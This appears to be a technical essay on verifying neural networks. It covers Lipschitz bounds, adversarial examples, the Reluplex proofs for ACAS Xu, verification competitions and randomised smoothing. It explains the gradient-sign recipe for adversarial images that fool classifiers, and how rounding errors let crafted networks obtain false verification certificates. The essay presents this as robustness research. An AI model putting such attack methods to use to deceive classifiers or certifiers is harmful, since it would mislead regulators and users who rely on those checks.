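The double bars denote size, so ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two inputs. For the function with the spike, L is 1,000,000. Some continuous functions have no Lipschitz constant. The slope of x², for example, grows without limit as x grows, although it never exceeds 2 between 0 and 1.

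With a known L, a single test can support a conclusion about inputs that nobody has run. Suppose a classifier gives a tested image its highest score for "seven", and that this score leads the runner-up by a margin m. Let L be a Lipschitz constant for the lead of "seven" over each other class. Moving a distance r away from the image reduces the lead by at most L × r, so "seven" stays ahead as long as r is less than m/L. (If L applies to each score separately, two scores can move towards each other, and the radius is only half as large.)

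If a classifier has a single input between 0 and 1, a Lipschitz constant L of 10, and a margin of 0.5 at every tested point, each test covers a radius of 0.05. Ten tests, at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, cover the whole interval. In this case, interpolating between the tests proves how the classifier behaves across the interval.

When each input consists of several numbers, we can define the distance between two inputs as the largest difference in any one number. Each test then covers a box with sides of 0.1. Two numbers need 10 × 10 = 100 tests, and five need 100,000. The images in MNIST, the set of handwritten digits that Le and Cao used, have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so covering all possible images of that size would take 10^784 tests. A computer that had run a billion tests a second since the Big Bang would have finished fewer than 10^27 of them.

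A smoother classifier would still need too many tests. If each test covered a radius of 0.25, a quarter of the full range from black to white, covering every possible image would take 2^784 tests, or about 10^236. One test would be enough at a radius of 0.5, but only because the classifier would give every possible image the same label.

These figures are also the best case, because they assume a margin of 0.5 at every tested point. Any classifier that uses more than one label has a boundary where two scores are equal, and tests near it have small margins and cover very little.

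Nearly all of those images are static, so interpolation would need fewer tests if it only had to cover the images that look like digits. But nobody has an exact description of which images those are. A tester can still use m/L to prove that the label stays the same within a small box around each test image. The value of that proof depends on how well the tester knows L.

### Multiplying the layers

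A network is a chain of layers, which suggests a simple way to bound L. If the first layer can stretch a distance by at most a factor of 3 and the second by at most 5, the two together can stretch it by at most 15. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W, the largest possible stretch is the spectral norm ‖W‖, which a computer can work out quickly. A ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, gives the result for a network of K such layers:

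L ≤ ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … × ‖W_K‖.

This bound is always valid, but it can be far too high. As *Lipschitz Networks and Distributional Robustness* (2018) points out, it can become looser every time one layer follows another. The bound multiplies the layers' norms as if the direction one layer stretches most were also the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose the first layer triples the first of two inputs and leaves the second unchanged, while the next layer triples the second and leaves the first unchanged. Each layer has a norm of 3, so the bound for the pair is 9, but no input is stretched by more than 3. For ten layers that alternate in this way, the bound is 59,049 and the true constant is 243.

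ReLUs loosen the bound further. A tiny network can compute |x| by feeding x to one ReLU and −x to another and adding the results. Each of its two layers has a norm of √2, so the bound is 2. The true constant is 1, because only one of the ReLUs is on at a time. If the same network used the absolute value in place of each ReLU, it would compute 2|x| and the bound of 2 would be exact. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the product has to hold for every activation function that doesn't stretch distances, so it cannot reflect the particular shape of a ReLU. The paper still calls the product arguably the most popular bound for large networks, because it is easy to compute.

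Khromov and Singh measured how loose the product bound is. They trained a small network to separate three classes of points in a plane. The steepest slope at any training point was 135.8, and the steepest at a million points spread over the whole region was 144.2. The product bound was 389.1, less than three times either figure. For ResNet50, a much deeper network that classifies images, the bound exceeded the steepest slope they found on a sample of training images by about 40 orders of magnitude.

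A bound that is 10^40 times too high gives a radius that is 10^40 times too small. Image files usually store each brightness as one of 256 levels, so the smallest change they can record is 1/255 of the full range. A radius many orders of magnitude smaller than that covers only the tested image.

Evidence suggests that the true constant is much closer to the measured slopes. When Khromov and Singh blended the 1,000 images with the steepest slopes for a smaller network, ResNet18, the typical slopes rose by less than a factor of two. But slopes measured at sample points give only a lower bound on L, because the function could be steeper between those points. A tester who used these slopes to justify interpolation would be assuming what needs to be proved. Computing L exactly is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for every large network.

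Vision transformers, a newer type of classifier, do not have even a product bound of this kind. Their attention layers multiply quantities that both depend on the input, so their slope, like that of x², can grow without limit unless the inputs are bounded.

The guarantee also depends on how distance is measured. These bounds use Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit change by ε, the distance is √784 × ε, or 28ε. A radius of 0.05 therefore guarantees the label against a change of only 0.0018 in every pixel at once, which is less than half of one brightness level.

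### The panda and the gibbon

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and other researchers found that classifiers are not smooth enough for loose bounds to be only a theoretical problem. As Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) summarise in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, an optimisation program could reliably find a tiny change to a correctly classified image that made the network misclassify it. On photographs, the change was often invisible. Images altered in this way are called adversarial examples. Other networks often misclassified an example made for one network, even when they had a different design or different training data.

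In the best-known example from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, GoogLeNet, a leading classifier at the time, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers added a faint pattern that GoogLeNet labelled "nematode" with 8.2% confidence when shown it alone. The combined image still looks like the same panda to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The pattern changed each number in the image by at most 0.007, about the smallest step that the image file could record.

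Researchers had suspected that deep networks were wildly nonlinear, with something like the spike above hidden between ordinary images. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a perfectly straight function is enough. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the inputs, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. An attacker who may change each input by at most ε does best by adding ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracting ε wherever it is negative. Every change then pushes the score the same way, and the total rise is

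ε × m̄ × n,

where m̄ is the average size of the weights and n is the number of inputs. The limit on each change stays at ε however large the image is, but the effect on the score grows with n.

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose every weight is 0.01 or −0.01. Changing one number from its minimum of 0 to its maximum of 1 moves the score by only 0.01, but if the attacker changes all of them by 0.007 in the right directions, the score rises by about 10.5. If the other scores stay the same, the softmax odds of the chosen class increase more than 30,000-fold.

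Deep networks are not linear, but the same recipe works on them if the attacker replaces the weights with the gradient, which gives the slope of the network's error with respect to each input:

change = ε × sign(gradient).

This takes one backward pass through the network. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, it raised the error rate of a maxout network to 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. People can still read the altered digits easily. The error rate of a linear model that distinguished threes from sevens rose from 1.6% to 99%.

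The result for the linear model proves that adversarial examples can occur without a hidden spike. It is harder to settle whether linearity is the main cause in deep networks, because their slopes change from region to region. Different training can also make similar networks far more resistant. When Goodfellow and colleagues enlarged the network and added altered digits to its training data, a method called adversarial training, its error rate on such digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

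### Why random checks nearby find nothing

A cautious tester might try random changes around each image to see whether the label holds. In the linear example above, suppose the tester randomly adds or subtracts 0.007 for each of the 150,528 numbers. Most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.03, nearly 400 times less than when the attacker chooses the signs. A random change would have to fall 194 standard deviations from the mean to have even half the attacker's effect.

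The tester would therefore record pass after pass. The zero-failure bound would correctly limit the share of random changes that fool the classifier, but that share was always negligible, and attackers do not choose their changes at random. Training with random noise also gave little protection. Goodfellow and colleagues trained two networks on digits with random changes of the same maximum size as the attacks, and the attacks still fooled them 86.2% and 90.4% of the time.

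These errors also repeat exactly. Running GoogLeNet on the altered panda image again, with the same configuration, gives "gibbon" at 99.3%. Batch-invariant kernels would only give the image the same wrong label on a busy server as on a quiet one. Retraining with a new seed may not help either, since separately trained networks often misclassify the same example.

Repeatability helps an attacker who has a copy of the model, because an image that fools the copy will also fool the product. Some of these images still work after being printed. OpenAI describes research in which people printed adversarial images on ordinary paper and photographed them with a phone, and a classifier still labelled a washer as a safe.

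### The best defended classifiers

Researchers now measure resistance with AutoAttack, a set of four attack programs. An image counts towards a model's robust accuracy only if the model labels it correctly and none of the attacks finds a change within the limit that makes the model wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that nearly all models without special training score below 10%. It also cites a criticism that AutoAttack's changes can be large enough for a detector to spot easily.

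In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) collected the results of all 186 models on RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for defended classifiers. This table gives the most robust model for each of three sets of photographs, next to the best ordinary accuracy of any model, defended or not.

| Dataset | Largest change allowed per number | Robust accuracy | Same model on unaltered images | Best model on unaltered images |
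|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

AutoAttack can make the best defended model misclassify about a fifth of the ImageNet photographs it normally gets right, using changes of at most 1.6% of the brightness range. On CIFAR-100, where the allowed change is twice as large, the fraction is two fifths. The true fractions may be higher, because AutoAttack can miss changes that would cause an error.

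The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so better ones may exist elsewhere. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 conference paper by Wu, Song and colleagues, reports robust accuracy of 74.97% on CIFAR-10 and 44.07% on CIFAR-100, both slightly below the leaderboard's best. Its models correctly classified 95.76% and 82.45% of unaltered images, respectively. Compared with the leaderboard's most robust CIFAR-100 model, the paper's model is less than one point lower in robust accuracy but seven points higher in ordinary accuracy.

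That trade-off matters to anyone choosing a model, but Bunzel complains that papers on defended models rarely show how much the defence lowers ordinary accuracy. The defended ImageNet models scored 8.5 percentage points lower on average than undefended models of the same design. The comparison is rougher for the other datasets, because many of the designs had no published undefended score and Bunzel used the closest match.

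### Stable labels in the wrong places

Even a classifier that resists every small change might still draw its boundaries where people would not. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this with four defended ImageNet classifiers whose robust accuracy ranged from 42% to 62%. For pairs of classifiers, they used an image generator to search for pictures that the two confidently labelled differently, for example one as "lion" and the other as "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each of the 1,008 pictures.

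Each person's answer matched the majority view of the other participants 85% to 87% of the time. On pictures designed to make two classifiers disagree, each classifier matched people's answers only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would.

The coin-toss figure mostly reflects the experiment's design. The two classifiers always disagreed and people could choose only between their two labels, so exactly one of the two matched each answer. The average for the four classifiers therefore had to be close to 50% whatever they had learned. The real finding is that none of the four did much better than the others. Seventeen other defended models, which played no part in making the pictures, provide better evidence. They matched people's answers 67.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% agreement between one person and another.

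The pictures came from a search for disagreement, so these rates do not measure how often the classifiers would be wrong on ordinary photographs. But on every picture that people clearly recognised, one of two well-defended classifiers was wrong. A proof that the label stays the same within m/L of an image would not have revealed these errors, because it would also hold around an image with the wrong label.

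### From scores to a label

A classifier's scores vary continuously with its input, but most products act on the label with the highest score, and that label can change abruptly. Suppose a car's camera system scores a scene 0.501 for "clear road" and 0.499 for "pedestrian". If the first score falls by 0.002 and the second rises by 0.002, the order reverses and the car brakes instead of driving on. The same thing happens in greedy decoding when two tokens are nearly tied.

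No design can avoid such jumps entirely. If we gradually blend a photograph that a classifier labels "panda" into one it labels "gibbon", the label must jump at least once along the way, because there are no intermediate values between labels. The label therefore has no Lipschitz constant, however smooth the scores are.

A designer can make the jumps safer by having the system refer an input to a person when the margin is small. With L = 10 and a minimum margin of 0.5, two inputs that get different labels must be at least 0.1 apart, because the lead of one label over the other has to change by at least 1 between them. The system then jumps only between labelling an input and referring it to a person. The 0.1 separation is guaranteed only if L really is 10. GoogLeNet would have passed almost any confidence check on the altered panda image, since it was more confident in the label "gibbon"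 than it had been in "panda" for the original.

### Text

For a language model, continuity does not guarantee even a tiny safe distance. Text is discrete, so two different messages differ by at least one token. Suppose the distance between two messages of equal length is the number of tokens that differ. Then d = 1/2 satisfies the definition of continuity for any tolerance t, because the only message within half a token of x is x itself.

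Every function of text is therefore continuous, including a table whose answer to each question about returns was set in advance by a coin toss. A carefully trained chatbot is continuous in the same sense, so continuity is not a reason to trust either of them on a new question.

A Lipschitz constant can give some information here, but usually not enough. Suppose the output is the probability that the shop's chatbot answers "No". If changing one token, such as "can" to "can't", can move that probability from 0 to 1, then L is at least 1 per token. With a decision threshold of 0.5, the output is never more than 0.5 from the threshold, so the guaranteed radius is at most half a token and covers only the tested message.

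Image files are discrete too, so the same trick works on them, and the scores also move in steps because the computer rounds them. But neighbouring brightness levels are so close together that a useful radius can contain a great many images, all of which a person would expect to get the same label. In text, by contrast, changing one word of a question can reverse the correct answer.

A language model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, and everything after that step is continuous. However, users can send only real tokens, whose embeddings are scattered points, so a guarantee that covers a radius around one embedding is useful only if the radius reaches another. The attention layers that prevent a simple product bound for vision transformers are also standard in language models. Even if the radius did reach another token, a guarantee that the answer stays the same would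 sometimes be undesirable. If the radius around "can" included "can't", the chatbot would give the same answer to customers who had asked opposite questions.

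## A collision-avoidance network with proved properties

Engineers have proved how some small networks behave on inputs that nobody has tested. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on avoiding other aircraft. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved several properties of an early neural-network prototype of the system in *Reluplex*.

ACAS Xu was originally a table that gave the best action for each combination of sensor readings. The table took up more than 2 GB, which is a lot for a computer certified to fly, so researchers trained networks to replace it. The networks take up less than 3 MB.

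The prototype consists of 45 networks, one for each combination of nine possible times until the aircraft lose vertical separation and five possible values of the previous advice. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Each has 300 ReLUs and computes five scores, one for each piece of advice: "clear of conflict", a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

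Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. If those encounters were independent and the system passed them all, the zero-failure bound would put its failure rate below two in a million for encounters of that kind. Katz and colleagues wanted to rule out certain failures completely.

One property they proved is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. The property applies when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead, and heading almost directly at the aircraft at 960 feet per second or more, while the aircraft itself is flying at 980 feet per second or more. The proof covers every combination of the five numbers within those limits, for all 42 networks to which the property applies.

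This guarantee is much weaker than it may sound. At those speeds the two aircraft close at more than 1,900 feet per second, so they are less than a second from meeting. A strong turn of 3 degrees per second would move the aircraft sideways by little more than 20 feet in that time. The property does not require the network to have warned the aircraft earlier, when a turn would have helped. The region also covers only about one forty-millionth of the full range of the five inputs.

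### Pushing a range through a network

A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is enough to show how such a proof works. Let x₁ and x₂ each be anywhere between 0 and 1, and let

z₁ = x₁ − x₂

z₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1

y = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂).

Suppose the specification requires y to stay below 1.2. The simplest method, interval propagation, works out the lowest and highest value that each quantity could have, one layer at a time:

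- z₁ is lowest when x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, and highest when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, so it lies between −1 and 1.
- z₂ is lowest when both inputs are 0 and highest when both are 1, so it also lies between −1 and 1.
- A ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each ReLU's output lies between 0 and 1.
- y is the sum of the two outputs, so it lies between 0 and 2.

These few additions give a guarantee for infinitely many inputs, whereas covering them one box at a time can take a huge number of tests. But the guarantee is too loose to prove that y stays below 1.2, because interval propagation treats the two ReLUs as independent although both depend on x₂. The first reaches 1 only if x₂ is 0, and the second only if x₂ is 1, so they never both reach 1 on the same input.

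One remedy is to split the input ranges into smaller ones and repeat the calculation for each. If we split the range of x₂ into n equal strips, the upper bound on y falls to 1 + 1/n, so six strips are enough to prove that y stays below 1.2. This works well when a network has only a few inputs, but an image has too many pixels for this method.

Another remedy is to track how each quantity depends on the inputs. When z is between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the line (z + 1)/2. The first ReLU is therefore at most (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 and the second at most (x₁ + x₂)/2. When we add these, x₂ cancels and leaves x₁ + 0.5, so y is at most 1.5. This bound is tighter than 2 and took only one pass through the network, but it still does not prove the property.

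### Splitting each ReLU into two cases

Once we know which ReLUs are on (passing their input unchanged) and which are off, y is a simple linear formula. With two ReLUs there are four cases:

| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Formula for y | Range of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 2x₁ − 1 | 0 to 1 |
| On | Off | x₁ − x₂ | 0 to 1 |
| Off | On | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Off | Off | 0 | 0 |

Every input falls into at least one of these cases, so y is never above 1, which proves the property. The bound is exact, because x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 give y = 1. If the specification had required y to stay below 0.9, the same method would have found this input as a counterexample.

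An ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2^300 such cases, or about 2 × 10^90. A practical verifier tries to avoid splitting most ReLUs into two cases. If the bounds show that a ReLU's input is always positive in the region, that ReLU is always on and needs no second case.

Katz and colleagues avoided many of the remaining splits by adapting the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving systems of linear constraints. Their program, Reluplex, searches for an input that would violate the property. It stores each ReLU's input and output as separate variables, and temporarily allows values that don't satisfy the ReLU function.

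The worked example is a small network whose output always equals its input, and the question is whether an input between 0 and 1 can give an output of at least 0.5. Reluplex starts with every value at zero and raises the output to 0.5. One ReLU must then output 0.5 while its own input is still 0, so Reluplex raises that input to 0.5. It then raises the network's input to 0.5 to match. All the values are now consistent, so Reluplex has found an answer without splitting either ReLU.

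Reluplex splits a ReLU into two cases only after repairing it five times. If every branch of the search ends in a contradiction, no input violates the property.

### Why no known method is always fast

Katz and colleagues also proved that deciding whether a violating input exists is NP-complete. That means a proposed input is easy to check by running the network on it, but a fast method for finding one would also give a fast method for every other problem whose answers are easy to check. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-complete problem.

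Their proof turns a known NP-complete puzzle, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. The puzzle is a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to make each letter true or false so that all the conditions hold. Let each letter be an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The network can compute "not C" as 1 − C, and the whole condition as

1 − ReLU(1 − (A + B + (1 − C))).

This gives 1 if at least one of the three parts is true, and 0 if none is. The last layer adds up the results. For a puzzle with 100 conditions, the output can reach 100 only if some choice of inputs satisfies them all. A verifier that could always quickly decide whether the output can reach 100 would therefore solve the puzzle quickly too. (Inputs to a network can also be fractions, so Katz and colleagues added ReLUs that rule out any value not close to 0 or 1.)

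The result describes the worst case, and networks trained for a practical task may be much easier to verify. For the property about an intruder straight ahead, Reluplex averaged 1,240 splits per network. After it split about 10% of the ReLUs, the bounds often determined whether each of the others was active or inactive.

### What Reluplex found

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. Some applied to most of the networks and others to only one.

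| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant and much slower intruder: the score for "clear" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 |
| Same situation: "clear" is never the worst advice | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | Proved | 7.8 |
| Intruder straight ahead, flying away more slowly: never "clear" | 42 | Proved | 3.5 |
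| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 |
| Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear" | 1 | Proved | 50 |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | False | 11 |
| Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 28 |
| Intruder far away, for another network: "clear" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 |

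Reluplex was run on 171 pairings of a network with a property. It proved the property in 130, found counterexamples in 36 and gave no answer in 5. General-purpose solvers did much worse on a set of eight easier questions. CVC4 and Z3 solved none of them within four hours per question, while Reluplex took at most 93 seconds per question.

The counterexample after "weak left" was a real defect. The network gave different advice from the table it was meant to replace. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

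The 35 counterexamples about the worst advice had a different explanation. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so after an earlier turn they may score "clear" worst even when the intruder is far away. The researchers later decided that this was acceptable, which meant the error in those 35 cases was in the specification rather than the networks, even though the property had looked reasonable to people who knew the system well.

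Katz and colleagues also measured how far they could change an input without changing the advice. For one test point, Reluplex took six seconds to prove that the advice stayed the same within a distance of 0.01, but four hours for 0.1. A wider region leaves more ReLUs undecided. This is probably also why Reluplex failed on the property about strong turns, which covers nearly every input.

None of these results shows that the aircraft would avoid a collision, because that depends on a series of advisories and on how both aircraft move. Katz and colleagues left that problem for later work. Some newer tools, such as CORA from the Technical University of Munich, can analyse a network together with a model of the machine it controls, for example to check that a car keeps a safe distance over a period of time.

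### The verifiers of 2025 and 2026

Reluplex is now mainly of historical interest, although researchers still build on it. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), for example, adapts it to the convolutional networks used for images. An annual competition compares Reluplex's successors on the same questions and on hardware of equal cost. The 2025 competition ranked seven tools on 25 sets of questions (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). The 2026 competition ranked thirteen on 30 sets, with 3,618 questions in all (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026).

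The same tool, α,β-CROWN, won both times. It combines case splitting with straight-line bounds like those in the small example, adjusting the slopes of the lines to make the bounds as tight as possible. It runs the calculations on a GPU. The runner-up in 2026 was Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University had Anthropic's Claude Code write in two months.

The ACAS Xu networks are still in the competition, with 186 questions. The organisers allow each tool an average of just under two minutes per question, so the tools probably no longer need hours. The largest network, an image classifier called VGGNet-16, has 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. Its 18 questions cover changes ranging from a single pixel to the whole image, so the network's size alone does not show how much a verifier can prove about it.

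A tool gets 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one, but the organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance. If one tool reports that a property holds and another reports that it fails, the second must produce a counterexample. A false claim that a property holds can therefore earn points if no other tool finds a counterexample. One entrant, SobolBox, sometimes concludes that a property holds because its search found no violations. Its developer describes these conclusions as high-confidence but unsound, meaning that they are not proofs.

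### Exact proofs and rounded networks

Many verifiers treat a network as a function of exact real numbers, but the deployed network rounds its results at almost every step, so the program on the aircraft computes a slightly different function from the one in the proof. The difference hardly matters when the winning score leads by a wide margin, but it can reverse a close result, just as it can change a language model's next token when two candidates are nearly tied.

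Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that the gap can make a verifier's claims false. For a trained network and a complete verifier, one designed to answer every question given enough time, they efficiently found inputs that violated the verifier's claims of robustness. They also constructed networks for which another verifier gave wrong results. This is more worrying for a regulator, because a dishonest supplier could in principle design a network to obtain a false certificate.

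Verifiers also round their own calculations. Exact arithmetic would have made Reluplex at least ten times slower, so Katz and colleagues used ordinary floating-point numbers. They measured the accumulated error after every 5,000 steps of one kind and rebuilt the equations if it exceeded one millionth. They acknowledged that these checks increased confidence in the results but did not guarantee them. By a strict standard, their 130 reported proofs are therefore only very strong evidence.

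Jia and Rinard concluded that a verifier must model rounding either accurately or conservatively. A conservative verifier widens every range slightly by rounding its lower limit down and its upper limit up, so the true value always stays inside. PyRAT, the French tool that came third in both competitions, keeps its bounds valid under floating-point rounding, though in the 2026 version its developers promise this only for ordinary processors, not GPUs.

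A verifier can allow for the deployed network's rounding in a similar way. Suppose a network uses 32-bit numbers to add 50 products whose absolute values total 1,000. Standard rounding-error analysis shows that the error in the sum is at most about 0.003, whatever the order of the additions. If two final scores are each within 0.003 of their exact values, rounding cannot change their order as long as the exact values differ by more than 0.006. In a real network, the verifier also has to include errors carried forward from earlier layers.

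Such a proof does not need the network to be repeatable. The property would still hold if the computer added the numbers in a different order on every run. Repeatability is necessary when the verifier models one particular sequence of rounded operations, because its conclusion applies only if the deployed network carries out exactly that sequence every time. An engineer might choose this approach when the margins are too small to absorb the worst possible error. Qin and colleagues proved that their language-model server, Vosti, has this kind of repeatability, but their proof does not establish any property of its answers.

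The competition's organisers met the same problem when they checked counterexamples. In earlier years they accepted inputs that missed the specification by a small tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. In 2026 they required the input to satisfy the specification exactly, and ran every network with fixed versions of the software. A tool still received its points if the output missed the required violation by no more than 0.0001, but the organisers did not use that result to penalise tools that had reported a proof.

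Ladner and colleagues explain that fixing the software makes these borderline decisions reproducible, but that they still depend on the software chosen. Another version might round differently and reverse the decision. This is a reasonable compromise for a competition, since every entrant is treated the same. An aircraft manufacturer would have to run the same software as the referee, or prove the property with enough margin to cover any difference.

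### What would count as an acceptable answer?

Large language models are far too large for these methods. Qwen3-235B, the model that wrote 80 different biographies of Feynman, has about 1,700 times as many parameters as VGGNet-16. Language models also use attention, which is harder to verify than simpler layers. One set of questions in the 2026 competition uses two vision transformers, which also rely on attention but have at most 76,000 parameters each. Their designers gave them only two or three layers to make them easier to verify, and the transformers classify only about 60% of ordinary images correctly. Two other sets include larger networks with vision transformers, but these networks have only four or five inputs. The closest the competition comes to language is a sentence classifier with about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs.

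Better algorithms and faster chips may narrow that gap, but they would not provide a specification. For ACAS Xu, the input set and output requirement are easy to write because the inputs are in feet, radians and feet per second, and the output is one of five pieces of advice. The developers also had a table to compare the network with.

For the shop's chatbot, the set of inputs might be "every message in which a customer asks about returning something after 40 days", and the requirement might be "the reply states the shop's policy correctly and does not mislead the customer". A person can judge most individual cases, but nobody can turn either phrase into inequalities over tokens. One could prove something narrower, such as that the first token is "No" for 500 listed messages, but the proof would not be very useful, since a tester could run those messages instead.

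Some requirements on text can be written exactly. For example, a company could require that no reply contain a number from a list of customers' payment cards. An ordinary program can then check each reply before the customer sees it and block any that contain one. This is much easier than proving that the model will never write such a number, and it works however unpredictable the model is. Proofs about the model are most needed for requirements that no simple program can check, but those requirements are also the hardest to write down.

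A second network could also check the output. One set of questions in the competition does this for images. A generator draws a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The specification requires the estimate to be close to the requested distance. A proof would show that it is, but the picture could still be wrong if the second network estimates distances inaccurately. Using a language model to check a chatbot would have the same weakness, and that model would be as difficult to verify as the chatbot.

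### Proofs for ordinary software

The lack of a specification is easier to see beside a case where one was available. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described how its model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a company that specialises in verifying programs.

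Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for testing open-source software. A fuzz test feeds a program many automatically generated inputs and watches for crashes, but it cannot try every possible input. Claude turned the existing fuzz tests into mathematical specifications, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, and then wrote proofs that 239 entry points to the libraries would not crash under stated conditions. A separate program, Rocq, checked every proof.

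This worked because "does not crash" has the same meaning for every program. Without knowing what a program is for, an engineer can require that it never read or write outside its own memory. The proof can then follow the machine instructions one by one. The work also exposed bugs that tests had missed for years, including one in an image decoder that appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory.

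It does not matter that a language model wrote the proofs. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that however much nonsense the model produces, the checker will reject any invalid proof and make it try again. The model doesn't need to be repeatable or predictable, because people rely on the checked proof and not on the process that produced it. Kleppmann expects proofs to become much easier to produce, and the hard part to become defining the specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that this has already happened.

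Clark Barrett, one of the researchers behind Reluplex, now runs a company that uses AI to verify ordinary software. Writing about this new industry in *Cyber Defence*, Metz notes that someone must first specify how an application should behave, and that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use it. For example, an image decoder that never crashes could still display every picture upside down.

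A proof about software may not cover faults in the layers the program runs on, just as a proof about a network that assumes exact arithmetic may not cover rounding errors. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes describes testing a verified version of the compression library zlib and finding a memory error in the runtime of Lean, the language used for the proof. Engineers could in principle extend the proof to the runtime, because they can state exactly what it must do. They could also prove that the software serving a chatbot never crashes, but the chatbot could still give a customer the wrong returns policy.

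## A classifier that adds random noise to obtain a guarantee

A verifier that tracks every ReLU can handle the small ACAS Xu networks, but large image classifiers are much harder to verify this way. Randomised smoothing avoids the problem by not examining the classifier's internals. It adds random noise to the input, so two runs on the same image can differ, but the noise also supports a guarantee about images that nobody has run through the classifier.

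Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with an ordinary image classifier. To label an image, their program makes many copies of it and adds fresh noise to every number in each copy, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. It then runs the classifier on all the copies and returns the most common class. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, which is the ideal version of this vote, taken over all possible noise.

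Suppose the winning class has a probability of at least p on each noisy copy, where p is more than one half. The smoothed classifier then gives the same class to every image within a Euclidean distance of

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

A fraction p of a normal distribution lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above the mean. For p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326. If black is 0, white is 1 and σ is 0.5, the radius is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16.

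### Why the vote cannot change nearby

The noisy copies of a panda photograph form a cloud centred on the original. If an attacker alters the photograph, the whole cloud moves with it. We know only that the base classifier labels at least 99% of the original cloud "panda".

In the worst case, the other 1% of the cloud lies directly in the path of the move, behind a flat boundary at right angles to that path. The noise is normally distributed in every direction, so this boundary must be 2.326 standard deviations from the original photograph, a distance of 1.163. "Panda" still has at least 90.8% of the cloud after a move of 0.5, and at least 62.8% after a move of 1.0. It can lose its majority only when the move reaches 1.163, which puts the centre of the cloud on the boundary.

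Cohen and colleagues proved that this flat boundary is the worst case. They also proved that R is the largest radius that can be guaranteed from p alone, because a classifier with this boundary would change its answer just beyond R. The proof does not depend on the network's design or size.

Within a distance of 1.0, an attacker can change 100 pixels by 25 brightness levels each, or 1,000 pixels by 8. But if the attacker spreads a change of 1.16 evenly over the 150,528 numbers in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, each number changes by only 0.003, less than one brightness level. Changing every number by 0.007, the limit in the panda and gibbon example, would give a distance of about 2.7, which is outside the guarantee.

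### Estimating p

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. Their program uses 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class, then 100,000 new ones to find a lower bound on p with 99.9% confidence. If the network classifies about 99,100 of the 100,000 copies as "panda", the lower bound is just over 0.99.

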